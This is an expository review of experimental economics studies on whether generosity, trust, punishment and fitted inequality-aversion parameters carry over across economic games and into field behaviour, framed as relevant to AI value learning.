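# Whether preferences inferred from one social context transfer to others in AI value learning

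## Are people who are generous in one situation generous in others?

Economists and psychologists measure generosity, trust and fairness with economic games, which are short tasks with fixed rules in which people divide real money, usually with strangers and often only once. A within-subject study gives the same people several of these games, so it can show whether someone who gives more than average in one also does so in another. This matters for AI value learning because a system that learns what people value usually has data on choices in one kind of situation and then has to predict choices or act in another. Preferences transfer, as the term is used here, if knowing a person's choice in one context improves the prediction of their choice in another.

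Most of the evidence comes from a few games. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the split, and then neither player gets anything. In the trust game, a first player sends money to a second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to send back. In the public goods game, members of a group pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally regardless of who paid in. The prisoner's dilemma is similar but has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. In punishment games, a player can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who treated that player badly (second-party punishment) or treated somebody else badly (third-party punishment).

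Psychology gave reason to doubt that generosity carries over between situations before anyone ran these comparisons. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) points to a long debate among psychologists over whether the person or the situation drives behaviour. Personality and social psychologists have typically found that the same person behaves quite differently from one situation to another.

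### Giving games move together

In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) made the best-known case for a single broad tendency to cooperate. They asked a large online sample to make eight kinds of decision for small stakes. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023) ran similar games in person, with stakes more than twenty times as high. They describe the pattern in both studies as a "cooperativeness syndrome", in which people who give more in the dictator game also tend to trust more, return more of what others entrust to them, and contribute more in group dilemmas.

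The clearest numbers come from *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study of non-student adults aged 20 to 59 from a suburb of Tokyo. Participants played two prisoner's dilemmas, two group dilemmas, two dictator games and the returning role in a trust game, each once and anonymously. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations among a set of measures. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, where 1 equals the variation in a single measure.

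Among the 358 people who played all seven games, the first factor had an eigenvalue of 3.629 and the second 0.407. Seven standardised measures have a total variance of 7, so the first factor accounts for about 52% of the variance and the second for about 6%. If the games were equally good indicators of the first factor, any two of them would correlate at roughly 0.5, which is high for single decisions by ordinary adults.

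The choice of games partly explains this consistency. Yamagishi and colleagues picked these seven because none of them allows strategy or sanctions, so a player's choice should reflect how much they care about the other person's outcome. Three of the formats also appear twice, and choices in two versions of the same game will be similar for reasons unrelated to a general trait. The result is good evidence that anonymous, one-shot giving is consistent across formats, but it cannot show that the same tendency governs punishment or bargaining, because the seven games include neither.

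### Punishment follows a different pattern

The picture changes when researchers add punishment. Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017), in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, started with a wider set of decisions and kept twelve of them for their final analysis. Two factors emerged. The first, which they called cooperation, covered eight decisions:

- sending money in the trust game, and returning it;
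- giving in the dictator game, and to charities;
- making offers in the ultimatum game;
- contributing to a public good, and leaving resources in a shared pool;
- helping another player in a computer game.

The second factor, punishment, covered second-party punishment, third-party punishment, and rejecting offers in the ultimatum and impunity games. The impunity game is a variant of the ultimatum game in which the proposer keeps their share even if the offer is rejected.

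The correlation between the two factors was below 0.04, so knowing that someone is a keen punisher barely helps predict whether that person gives. Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2021) found the same two factors, with a correlation of -0.1, in a later experiment that used the same twelve decisions (*Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*). They also note that Böckler and colleagues had earlier found a similar pair and named them altruistically motivated and norm-motivated prosocial behaviour.

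In the 2017 study, the cooperation factor explained only 18% of the variation in the twelve decisions, and the punishment factor explained another 15%. Together, they explained about a quarter of the differences between people in the eight cooperative decisions. The rest was specific to each game or was noise. A game's loading on a factor works like a correlation between the two, and the loadings here ranged from 0.42 for charitable donations to 0.60 for the dictator game. Multiplying two games' loadings gives the correlation between them that the common factor implies. For charitable donations and the dictator game, this is 0.25, about half the typical correlation in the Japanese data.

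Rostovtseva and colleagues ran the broadest recent test. They had 176 people aged 18 to 30, most of them students at the University of Groningen, make decisions in ten everyday scenarios. For example, two students had to divide the work on a joint report, two cyclists ahead of the pack had to decide who would ride in the wind, and someone who had found a winning lottery ticket had to make an offer to a bystander. Seven of the decisions measured generosity, fair offers, trust, trustworthiness, sharing work, not free-riding, and yielding to a friend's preferred meeting place, and most of the correlations among them were positive and significant. Willingness to punish and the minimum offer a person would accept correlated with each other, but not with those seven.

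Cooperation in the stag hunt had little relation to behavior in other games. In this game, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Rostovtseva and colleagues found that stag hunt cooperation correlated only with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the 2017 experiment, it loaded below 0.16 on both factors, and Chierchia and colleagues dropped it. We would expect these results if the stag hunt mostly measures people's beliefs about their partner. Even a selfish player should cooperate if they expect their partner to, and a kind player may not risk cooperating if they expect their partner not to.

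These studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. The cooperative phenotype study also produced a second factor, for punishment, and Rostovtseva and colleagues found that its pattern of correlations largely matched their own. The Japanese analysis has only one factor because it left out the punishment games. The number of dimensions of prosociality a study finds depends heavily on which decisions it includes. When Rostovtseva and colleagues added a single decision, the offer in the ultimatum game, their second component changed considerably. Isabel Thielmann and colleagues have proposed a framework that sorts situations by the motives they allow a person to express, and these results fit it. People's choices correlate across games that mostly offer a chance to give at a cost to themselves. Punishment also involves anger, norms and rivalry, while games of coordination and risk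 also involve beliefs about other people.

Trust should depend on beliefs as well as generosity, because sending money to a stranger makes financial sense only if the sender expects some of it back. Even so, trust loaded on the cooperation factor at 0.51 in 2017 and 0.53 in 2021. People who trust more also tend to give more, at least in anonymous one-shot games.

### One act, opposite motives

Rejected offers in the ultimatum game show how misleading it can be to infer preferences from a single act. In Yamagishi and colleagues' full sample of 453 people, rejecting an unfair offer was almost unrelated to overall generosity, even though it can look like a sign that a person cares about fairness. More than half of the sample rejected at least one unfair offer. On an overall score of prosocial behaviour, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, these people averaged 0.04 and everyone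 else averaged -0.03.

The average combined two groups of rejecters. In one group, 144 people had also paid to punish unfair strangers in a third-party punishment game, and they scored 0.35 on prosocial behaviour. The other 119 rejected unfair offers to themselves but spent nothing to punish unfairness towards others, and they scored -0.33. In a questionnaire after one of the prisoner's dilemmas, the second group also reported more satisfaction at the prospect of exploiting a cooperative partner. Yamagishi and colleagues call the first group altruistic punishers and the second spiteful punishers. A system with data only on ultimatum rejections could not tell the two groups apart, even though it would need to make opposite predictions about how they treat other people.

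The studies still conflict on whether third-party punishment is linked to prosociality. In the Japanese sample, third-party punishers were more prosocial than people who did not punish, with average scores of 0.40 and -0.31, a gap that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In the two experiments by Chierchia and colleagues, third-party punishment loaded on cooperation at 0.09 and -0.01, both close to zero. The samples, stakes and procedures all differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict. Until someone resolves it, third-party punishment is a poor basis for inferring generosity in a new population.

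### Passing states can erase the differences

A person's position can change even within the cooperation factor. In their 2017 experiment, Chierchia and colleagues told some participants before the games that they would soon spend ten minutes with a group of puppies, supposedly to help train therapy dogs. In the same games, this expectation raised cooperation scores by 0.47 relative to a control group that expected only to read a text.

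Their 2021 experiment raises a more serious problem for forecasting, because a measure that predicted cooperation among calm and angry participants barely predicted it among anxious ones. Two weeks after the games, the researchers assessed each participant's social value orientation, a standard measure of how someone prefers to divide resources with another person. In the control group, prosocial participants scored 0.56 higher on cooperation than selfish ones. The gap was 1.17 among participants whom the researchers had angered with unfair feedback on an essay. It was 0.07 among those anxiously waiting for a simulated job interview, because the selfish participants cooperated about as much as the rest.

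Other changes of context affect people's relative positions less. Rostovtseva and colleagues had each person make every decision three times, once with no information about the partner and twice after watching a silent 20-second video of the partner's face. People gave more to partners whose faces a separate panel had rated as trustworthy or generous, even though those ratings were unrelated to how the partners behaved. Yet individuals stayed fairly consistent across the three rounds. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation due to differences between people rather than between one person's repeated choices, was 0.82 for generosity and 0.52 for trustworthiness.

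### Identical payoffs, different choices

Most comparisons between games change many things at once, including the payoffs, the number of players, the story and the order of moves. In *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas*, Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020) instead presented the same incentives in two formats. Their online experiment had 114 people in the final analysis.

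In the basic public goods game, each of four players has 20 points and may put any number of them into a pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.4 and divide it equally, so a player gets back only 0.35 points for each point contributed. If players may contribute only 5 or 20, and the other three each contribute 20, a player who also contributes 20 earns 28 points. A player who contributes 5 keeps 15 and receives 22.75 from the pot, for a total of 37.75. Mullett and colleagues presented these same payoffs again as a plain choice between cooperating and defecting. They built two more pairs of games in the same way, using pots whose returns grew or shrank as contributions rose. Someone whose choices depend only on who gets how much should behave the same way in both formats.

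People who contributed more, and whose contributions rose more steeply with those of others, were less likely to defect in the two-option dilemmas. The model predicting defection had a McFadden R-squared of 0.102. This statistic measures how much a model improves on guessing the overall rate of a yes-or-no outcome, and it is not comparable with a squared correlation. When people had to choose without knowing what the others had done, it fell to 0.025, probably because guesses about other players added noise.

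However, 28% of responses were unambiguous preference reversals, in which subjects cooperated in one format and defected in the other under identical incentives. The rate was 31% for the basic version, 37% for the version with shrinking returns and 16% for the version with growing returns, where cooperating with cooperators pays best. Mullett and colleagues also classed 69% of their subjects as conditional cooperators, who match what others contribute. In a prisoner's dilemma with a single partner who had already cooperated, 44% of these conditional cooperators defected, compared with 92% of the payoff-maximisers. The label therefore helps predict how people will behave, but not reliably.

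Some of the 28% must be due to carelessness or indecision, but it is unclear how much, since the subjects never faced the identical question twice and there is no baseline for how often people contradict themselves by chance. Carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate was still 26% after the researchers removed 37 people who had failed comprehension or attention checks. The researchers think people have a stable leaning towards or away from cooperation, and that each task format prompts a different strategy for acting on it. A further result supports the idea that this general leaning carries over. Contributions under one incentive structure predicted two-option choices under a different structure as well as they predicted choices under the same one. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) found a similar mixture of correlation and inconsistency across four games.

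### From the laboratory to the street

For value learning, the harder test is whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) is one of the most systematic attempts to find out. In the study, 363 people came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had helped or given in the past. On the second, they played seven games. On the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and small change, and encountered a situation the researchers had staged as they left.

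Each participant met a man who either needed help carrying two boxes downstairs, asked to borrow a phone, or was collecting for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. Responses varied, with 88% carrying the boxes, 70% lending the phone, 58% giving to the children's charity and 33% giving to the environmental one. Participants' decisions in the games did not predict whether they would help or give. Of 48 correlations between game decisions and field behaviour, one was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The game decisions had correlated well with one another, so participants had not been choosing at random.

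The experiment makes a strong link between games and everyday helping very unlikely, but it is compatible with a weak one because few people faced each situation, between 44 and 73. If the true correlation were 0.14, a study of 50 people would find a significant result only about one time in six. Pooling the three donation situations gives 180 people, but the chance of detecting that correlation is still slightly below half.

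The wider literature shows a weak link between social preferences measured in the laboratory and behaviour in the field. The published article, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), adds a systematic review of earlier studies. Wang and Navarro-Martínez report that the average correlation between laboratory and field in that review was 0.14, and that 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. If journals prefer positive findings, as Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez suspect, the true average may be even lower.

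One could object that an abstract game shouldn't be expected to predict whether a person will carry boxes. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested this objection by making the game more like the field situation, one step at a time. Across three experiments, 440 people played some version of the dictator game and, a few days later, walked past a woman collecting for a medical or humanitarian cause in a university square.

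- In the standard game, with another student as the recipient, the correlation with the later donation was 0.21.
- Replacing the student with a charity did not help, and the correlation stayed at about 0.18.
- When participants first had to earn the money by typing in strings of letters and numbers, it jumped to about 0.58.
- When they also had to give the money face to face, to an assistant holding a bucket at the laboratory door, it reached 0.65.

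A correlation of 0.65 between two single acts is remarkably high, but by the last step the game closely resembled the field situation. It was itself an in-person request for a charitable donation, which participants answered with cash they had earned. It differed from the field situation mainly in the charity and in participants' knowledge that they were in an experiment. A few weeks later, the researchers also emailed participants a link to volunteering opportunities and recorded who clicked on it. None of the features added to the game improved the prediction of who clicked. Making a measurement more like its target improves predictions of that target, but not of other prosocial behaviour.

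Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, argue that research on whether games predict behaviour in the field has been held back by a lack of agreement on which field settings each game should match. Without that agreement, a game's defenders can dismiss a failed prediction as one the game was never meant to make, or invent an analogy after a successful one. To set expectations in advance, they reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals, used a language model to extend the review to more journals, and surveyed experimental economists. Of the 52 papers, 34 named at least one real setting. Among those that used dictator games, 39% mentioned political and social issues, 33% social and household life, and 28% charity. Papers on trust games mentioned labour relations as often as household life, and never mentioned charity. Papers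 on public goods games most often mentioned group dynamics and schemes of pay and sanctions.

The list shows where researchers expect transfer, but it does not show that transfer occurs. Because researchers connect the dictator game with situations as varied as household bargaining, taxation, tipping and military action, a developer of a value-learning system has little reason to assume that one measure of "generosity" will work in all of them.

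### How much of the gap is measurement error?

Everything above is open to a serious statistical objection, because most studies measure a person with a single choice, and single choices are noisy. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2022), in *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior*, compare this to grading a student on one multiple-choice question. They point out that individual items on a well-known intelligence test correlate with each other at only about 0.15, while the two large batteries built from such items correlate at about 0.80.

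Psychometricians describe the problem with the idea of reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects stable differences between people. Noise in either of two measures drags down the correlation between them. Spearman's classic correction estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

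Suppose that a game and a field behaviour correlate at 0.25, and that each has a reliability of 0.5. The denominator is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5, so the corrected correlation between the underlying tendencies is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, twice the raw correlation. A reliability of 0.5 is plausible, given the intraclass correlation of 0.52 for trustworthiness in the Groningen experiment. With the same reliabilities, the average correlation of 0.14 between laboratory and field would rise to 0.28.

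Repeated measurement reduces noise. If the average correlation between choices is r, the reliability of the sum of k choices is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Haesevoets and colleagues report an experiment with 16 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where the average correlation between versions was 0.36. The formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the sum of all 16, which is the figure they report. Four versions would give about 0.69, and one version only 0.36.

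Their review also confirms that people behave more consistently across similar games. The average correlation in behavior was 0.31 across five games in which self-interest conflicts with joint benefit. It fell to 0.22 when they added the dictator and ultimatum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In another experiment, behavior correlated at 0.75 between different versions of the public goods game and at 0.63 between different versions of a shared-resource game. The correlation between the two games, with stakes and incentives matched, was 0.44.

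In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) tested whether aggregation also helps outside the laboratory. They gave 178 Belgian students eight rounds each of three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, in which players decide how much to take from a shared pool. The students also completed twelve measures of everyday prosocial behaviour, including blood donation, volunteering, commuting and recycling. The table shows how the average correlation changes when one combines the game rounds, the everyday behaviours, or both.

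| Game | One round, one behaviour | All rounds, one behaviour | One round, all behaviours | All rounds, all behaviours | Reliability of the eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Public goods game | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

The objection holds up well for the prisoner's dilemma, where a good part of the weak correlation in single-choice studies comes from measuring people only once. Combining multiple measurements on both sides raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.28, and correcting for the remaining noise would raise it to about 0.35.

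The commons dilemma results are evidence against a purely statistical explanation. The reliability was 0.93 for the eight rounds and 0.81 for the combined measure of everyday behaviour, so noise could have weakened the correlation only slightly. The correlation was 0.12, or 0.14 after correcting for unreliability. People were highly consistent in how much they took from the pool, but the amounts they took were almost unrelated to how they said they behaved elsewhere. The everyday measures were also self-reports, which people who like to see themselves as generous may inflate.

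The donation experiments by Wang and Navarro-Martinez support the same conclusion. Noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate, so a correlation of 0.65 between one game decision and one street donation implies that both were reasonably reliable. (Some participants may have remembered the bucket at the laboratory door and tried to be consistent, which would make these acts look more reliable than they are.) If the standard dictator game and the street donation each have a reliability of about 0.65, correcting for noise raises their observed correlation from 0.21 to only about 0.32. On these figures, noise accounts for about a quarter of the gap between 0.21 and 0.65. Most of the rest comes from the difference in context.

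The correction is also easy to misuse. It estimates how strongly two tendencies are related, but it doesn't improve a forecast made from one noisy choice. In the worked example, the underlying correlation is 0.5, but a single game choice still has a correlation of only 0.25 with a single field act. A very long record of game choices would raise the correlation with a single field act to about 0.35. It would reach 0.5 only with long records of both game choices and field acts.

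### What a correlation is worth to a forecaster

A correlation is easier to interpret as a forecast. If generosity in the game and in the field is measured in standard deviations from the average, the best linear forecast of a person's field behaviour is their game score multiplied by the correlation. Someone 2 standard deviations above average in the game is more generous there than about 98% of people. With a correlation of 0.14, the best forecast puts that person 0.28 standard deviations above average in the field, ahead of only about 61%. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average shrinkage. A system that skips it and assumes that an exceptional giver in one context is exceptional everywhere will usually be wrong by a wide margin.

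A correlation of r multiplies the typical prediction error by √(1 − r²), compared with guessing the average for everyone. At r = 0.4, which is high for this literature, the factor is 0.92, so errors fall by about 8%. At r = 0.14 they fall by 1%. The last column of the table below gives the chance (50% for a coin toss) that, of two people picked at random, the one who was more generous in the game is also more generous in the field.

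| Correlation | Where it occurs | Forecast for someone 2 standard deviations above average | Reduction in typical error | Correct ordering of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Average between games and field behaviour (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez) | 0.28 | 1% | 54% |
| 0.31 | Average among five social dilemma games (Haesevoets and colleagues) | 0.62 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.40 | Illustration | 0.80 | 8% | 63% |
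| 0.65 | Donation game closely matched to the field (Wang and Navarro-Martinez) | 1.30 | 24% | 73% |

These figures assume that generosity follows a bell curve, but real donations do not. About half of the people Wang and Navarro-Martinez approached in the square gave nothing, so the table shows only rough magnitudes.

Correlations also don't measure how much people give. They show whether people who give more than others in one context also do so in another, and the average can change between contexts while the ranking stays the same. In the charity version of the dictator game, participants who were given €5 by the experimenters donated €2.24 on average. A different group, playing with money they had earned, gave €1.34 to the same charity. The people who later walked past the collector in the square without donating had given an average of €1.96 in the charity game with unearned money.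 A system that learned from that game would have inferred that they give away about two fifths of what they have.

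## Does a utility function fitted in one game predict the same person's choices in another?

A utility function is a formula that gives higher scores to the outcomes a person prefers, and it gives more specific predictions than a correlation between games does. A few choices are enough to estimate how much a person cares about other people's payoffs, and these estimates give a definite prediction for any new game with known payoffs. The estimates transfer if these predictions are more accurate than ones made without the estimates.

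The best-known function of this kind is the inequality-aversion model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For a person who receives x while one other player receives y, it is:

utility = x − α(y − x), if the other player has more

utility = x − β(x − y), if the other player has less

Alpha, the envy parameter, is how much utility a person loses for each pound they are behind. Beta, the guilt parameter, is how much they lose for each pound they are ahead. A selfish person has zero for both. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody's guilt exceeds their envy, and that people with more of one tend to have more of the other.

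Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested whether these numbers carry over from one game to another. They had 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, play four two-player games once each, with no feedback until the end. They dropped 11 people whose answers gave no clear estimate, leaving 61. They chose games in which inequality aversion was already known to explain aggregate behaviour, which made the test fairly favourable to the inequality-aversion model.

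### Fitting one person

The parameters come from two of the games. In the ultimatum game, each person marks whether they would accept each possible split of £20. In a modified dictator game, each person makes 21 choices between two options. One option always gives them £20 and the other player nothing. The alternative pays both players the same amount, which rises from £0 to £20 each over the 21 choices.

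Imagine someone who accepts £5 in the ultimatum game but rejects £4. Blanco and colleagues take the midpoint, £4.50, as the offer at which such a person doesn't mind either way. Rejection gives both players nothing, so the utility of accepting £4.50 must be zero. The proposer would keep £15.50, which is £11 more:

4.5 − 11α = 0, so α = 4.5/11, or about 0.41

In the dictator game, the same person keeps the £20 when the alternative is £8 each, but switches to the equal payoff at £9 each. The point of indifference is about £8.50 each. An equal payoff involves no guilt, and keeping everything puts the person £20 ahead:

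20 − 20β = 8.5, so β = 1 − 8.5/20 = 0.575

The choices show only that alpha is between 0.33 and 0.50 and beta is between 0.55 and 0.60. Taking the midpoints is a convention, and the predictions below are the same for any values in those ranges.

The third game is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. If both cooperate, they get £14 each, and if both defect, £10 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets £17 and leaves the other with £7. After the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate too, for a utility of 14, or defect, for a utility of 17 − 10β. Cooperation is better if 14 > 17 − 10β, which means β > 0.3. For our imaginary person, defecting is worth only 17 − 5.75 = 11.25, so they should cooperate. The model also makes predictions for this person's other decisions:

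- **Responding to defection.** Defecting gives 10, and cooperating gives 7 − 10α, or about 2.9. The person should defect, as should everyone else whose alpha is zero or more.
- **Moving first.** Defecting gives 10 for certain, because the other player will defect too. Cooperating gives 14 if the other player reciprocates and 2.9 otherwise, so the person should cooperate only if they put the chance of reciprocation above about 64%.
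- **Making an ultimatum offer.** Every pound kept beyond half of the £20 adds £1 to the person's payoff and widens the gap by £2, which costs 2β, or 1.15. The person should offer £10.
- **Contributing to a public good.** In the fourth game, each player has £10, and every pound contributed returns £0.70 to both players. A contribution of £1 therefore costs the contributor £0.30 and shrinks their lead by £1. Anyone with beta below 0.3 should give nothing, whatever they expect from the other player. This person should match the contribution they expect, and give no more.

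### Right totals, wrong people

The table compares these rules with what people did. The fifth column shows the overlap we would expect if a person's parameters were unrelated to the choice. The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half. Blanco and colleagues assumed that first movers knew the distribution of beta in the group and expected everyone with beta above 0.3 to reciprocate. Under those assumptions, the chance of reciprocation is 67% and the threshold is an alpha of 0.52.

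| Choice | Who should make it | Number who should | Number who did | Overlap expected by chance | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an equal split | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 16 | 18 |
| Contribute nothing | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Defect after the other cooperates | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 12 | 16 |

In the first three rows, the model's predicted totals were about right, and Blanco and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the actual totals. But the people who made each choice were mostly not the ones the model predicted would make it. Of the 33 people with beta above 0.5, 18 (55%) offered the equal split, as did 42% of those with lower betas, for whom the model allows smaller offers. In the public goods game, 13 of the 20 people with beta below 0.3 contributed, and 10 of them gave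 at least half their money, although the model predicts that none of them would give anything. Mistaken beliefs about the other player can't explain this, because the model's prediction is the same whatever a person believes.

A model can predict how many people will make a choice without predicting which people will make it. If it predicts that 20 out of 61 people will give nothing and 17 do, the totals are close even if those 17 were picked at random. Much of the earlier support for inequality aversion came from comparing different groups of people in different games, which can test only totals. The parameters for the whole group also seem to support the model. When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single utility function to everyone's choices at once, they got an alpha of 0.91 and a beta of 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. This function fit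 significantly better than a selfish model, but it included so much noise that an option worth £1 more in utility would be chosen only about 52% of the time.

The last row of the table shows the reverse. The model badly underestimates the number of defectors among the second movers, predicting 20 when there were 38, but beta helps to identify who defected. Of the 20 people below the 0.3 threshold, 16 defected, compared with 22 of the 41 above it (p = 0.055). The correlation between beta and cooperation was 0.34, which is clearly significant.

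Beta ranked people informatively here, but the model's threshold of 0.5 was too low. At least 33 people had a beta above it, and only 23 cooperated. With that threshold, the model classifies 35 of the 61 second movers correctly, while guessing that everyone would defect gets 38 right. Reciprocity can't explain the error, because the first mover has just been kind, which should make people more cooperative than their beta implies. A better candidate is the model's assumption that guilt rises in a straight line with the size of the gap. The dictator game measures guilt over a gap of £20, while the gap in the prisoner's dilemma is £10, and people may mind the larger gap more than twice as much. A curved formula could correct the threshold, but Blanco and colleagues point out that it would not fix the individual predictions in the other games, because it would leave people in the same order.

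The two failures have different remedies. If only the threshold is wrong, a small sample of other people's choices in the new game is enough to correct the forecast, because it shows how common cooperation is there. If the ranking is wrong, as it mostly was for the public good, only more information about the individual will help.

Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, found a similar problem using simple labels instead of fitted parameters. In an online experiment with 232 people, they used a sequential prisoner's dilemma to label each person, mainly as selfish or as a conditional cooperator. They then asked how much each person would contribute to a public good for every possible average contribution by three others. Of the 134 people first labelled conditional cooperators, 125 (93%) got that label again in the second game, but so did 79% of the whole sample. Of the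 78 first labelled selfish, only 27 were selfish in the second game and 44 were conditional cooperators. Predicting that these 212 people would keep their first label is correct for 152 of them, while predicting that they would all be conditional cooperators is correct for 169. Eichenseer and Moser suggest that confusion about the rules of the longer public good task may make some selfish people look cooperative.

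### What the correlations show

The correlations between people's decisions in Blanco and colleagues' experiment show that they were not choosing at random. If they had been, no utility function could have predicted their choices well.

| | Dictator choice (β) | Ultimatum offer | Public good contribution | Cooperation as first mover | Cooperation as second mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accepted offer (α) | −0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
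| Dictator choice (β) | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Ultimatum offer | | | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Public good contribution | | | | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Cooperation as first mover | | | | | 0.43 |

The correlation between the two inequality parameters was −0.03, so a person's envy did not predict their guilt. Like our imaginary person, 23 of the 61 people had more guilt than envy, which contradicts Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that guilt never exceeds envy. A system that had data only on how someone responds to unfair offers would therefore have no basis for estimating their guilt. This fits the Japanese finding that both generous and spiteful people reject such offers.

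Second-mover cooperation correlates most strongly with the other decisions, at between 0.34 and 0.49 with four of them. Neither of the two decisions used to fit the model correlates nearly as strongly with the others. Blanco and colleagues also found 20 people who were consistent in a way that the model doesn't describe. Nine of them offered an equal split, cooperated in both roles and gave at least half their money to the public good, and eleven did none of these things. If the four decisions were unrelated, we would expect only about eight such people in total. They noticed this pattern in the data, so it needs confirmation in a new sample, but it suggests that people did have some stable tendencies across the games.

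Blanco and colleagues think the formula works for groups because it can stand in for several motives, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs in one game and reciprocity in another. Since these motives are only weakly related within a person, a parameter that measures one predicts the other poorly. Some of the correlations may also come from expectations. Inequality aversion doesn't explain why people who cooperate as second movers also cooperate as first movers, but they would if they expected others to behave as they do.

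The experiment had only 61 participants, so an observed correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.37. Each parameter was estimated from a single switching point, and nobody made the same decision twice, so we can't tell how much noise weakened the correlations. The results are strong evidence against using two short lists of choices to predict an individual's behaviour, but a better-measured utility function might still predict it.

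### More choices per person

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, measured preferences much more thoroughly. They gave university students in Zurich 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person, and gave them the same choices again three months later. The cost of raising or lowering the other person's payoff varied across choices. In 78 of them, the other person had first done something kind or unkind.

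Bruhin and colleagues' utility function is related to Fehr and Schmidt's. When a person is ahead, x − β(x − y) can be rewritten as (1 − β)x + βy, so β is the weight on the other person's payoff. When the person is behind, the weight is −α. Our imaginary person thus has a weight of 0.575 when ahead and −0.41 when behind. Bruhin and colleagues estimated both weights, along with adjustments for kind and unkind treatment.

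They then fitted a finite mixture model, which assumes that a population consists of a few types and estimates each type's parameters and each person's most probable type. Three types gave the clearest classification of the 160 people they analysed. The estimates in the table are from the second session.

| Type | Share of people | Weight on the other's payoff when ahead | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
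| Strongly altruistic | 36% | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | 54% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Behindness averse | 10% | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.33 |

None of the types is inequality averse in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, which means feeling guilt when ahead and envy when behind. This result may be specific to the students, or to choices that never included an equal split. Bruhin and colleagues cite a survey of 3,500 people in Germany in which about two thirds disliked inequality in both directions.

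The types were fairly stable. After three months, 121 of the 160 people (76%) were in the same type, compared with about 41% expected by chance given the sizes of the types. The exception was the behindness-averse type, with only 9 of its 19 members still in it at the second session.

Bruhin and colleagues tested transfer to new games by using the second session's estimates to predict choices in ten trust games from the same session. If the first player trusts, the second can either keep 1,200 points and leave the first with nothing, or pay a cost to leave the first with 900 points. The cost ranges from 0 to 900 points across the ten games. Leaving noise aside, the estimates imply that strong altruists should repay trust at any cost up to about 880 points, moderate altruists only up to about 90, and behindness-averse people never.

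The predictions were partly right. Strong altruists were by far the most trustworthy, and became less so only when the cost was high enough to leave them well behind. But the moderate altruists and the behindness-averse also often repaid trust at low and medium costs, and did so about equally often. The results were also surprising in two further games, in which people could pay to reward or punish someone for an earlier choice. Both altruistic types punished unkind choices, although their estimated parameters implied that they never would. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and hostility were more obvious in these games than in the ones they had used to fit the model.

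The measure of overall gain was the share of the variation in behaviour that each set of information explained. The benchmark used personality traits, cognitive ability, age, gender, income and field of study.

| Information used | Trust games | Reward and punishment games |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Benchmark and prediction from the person's type | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| Benchmark and prediction from the person's own parameters | 34.3% | 25.1% |
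| Benchmark and both predictions | 37.4% | 30.2% |

Adding the type-based prediction cuts the typical error by about 17% in the trust games and 13% in the others, which are large gains for this literature. Three sets of parameters, one per type, do as well as 160 individual sets because individual estimates pick up noise in a person's choices that averaging over a type removes. Assigning people to types still took 117 choices from each person, so the result doesn't mean that a system could learn someone's type from a handful of observations.

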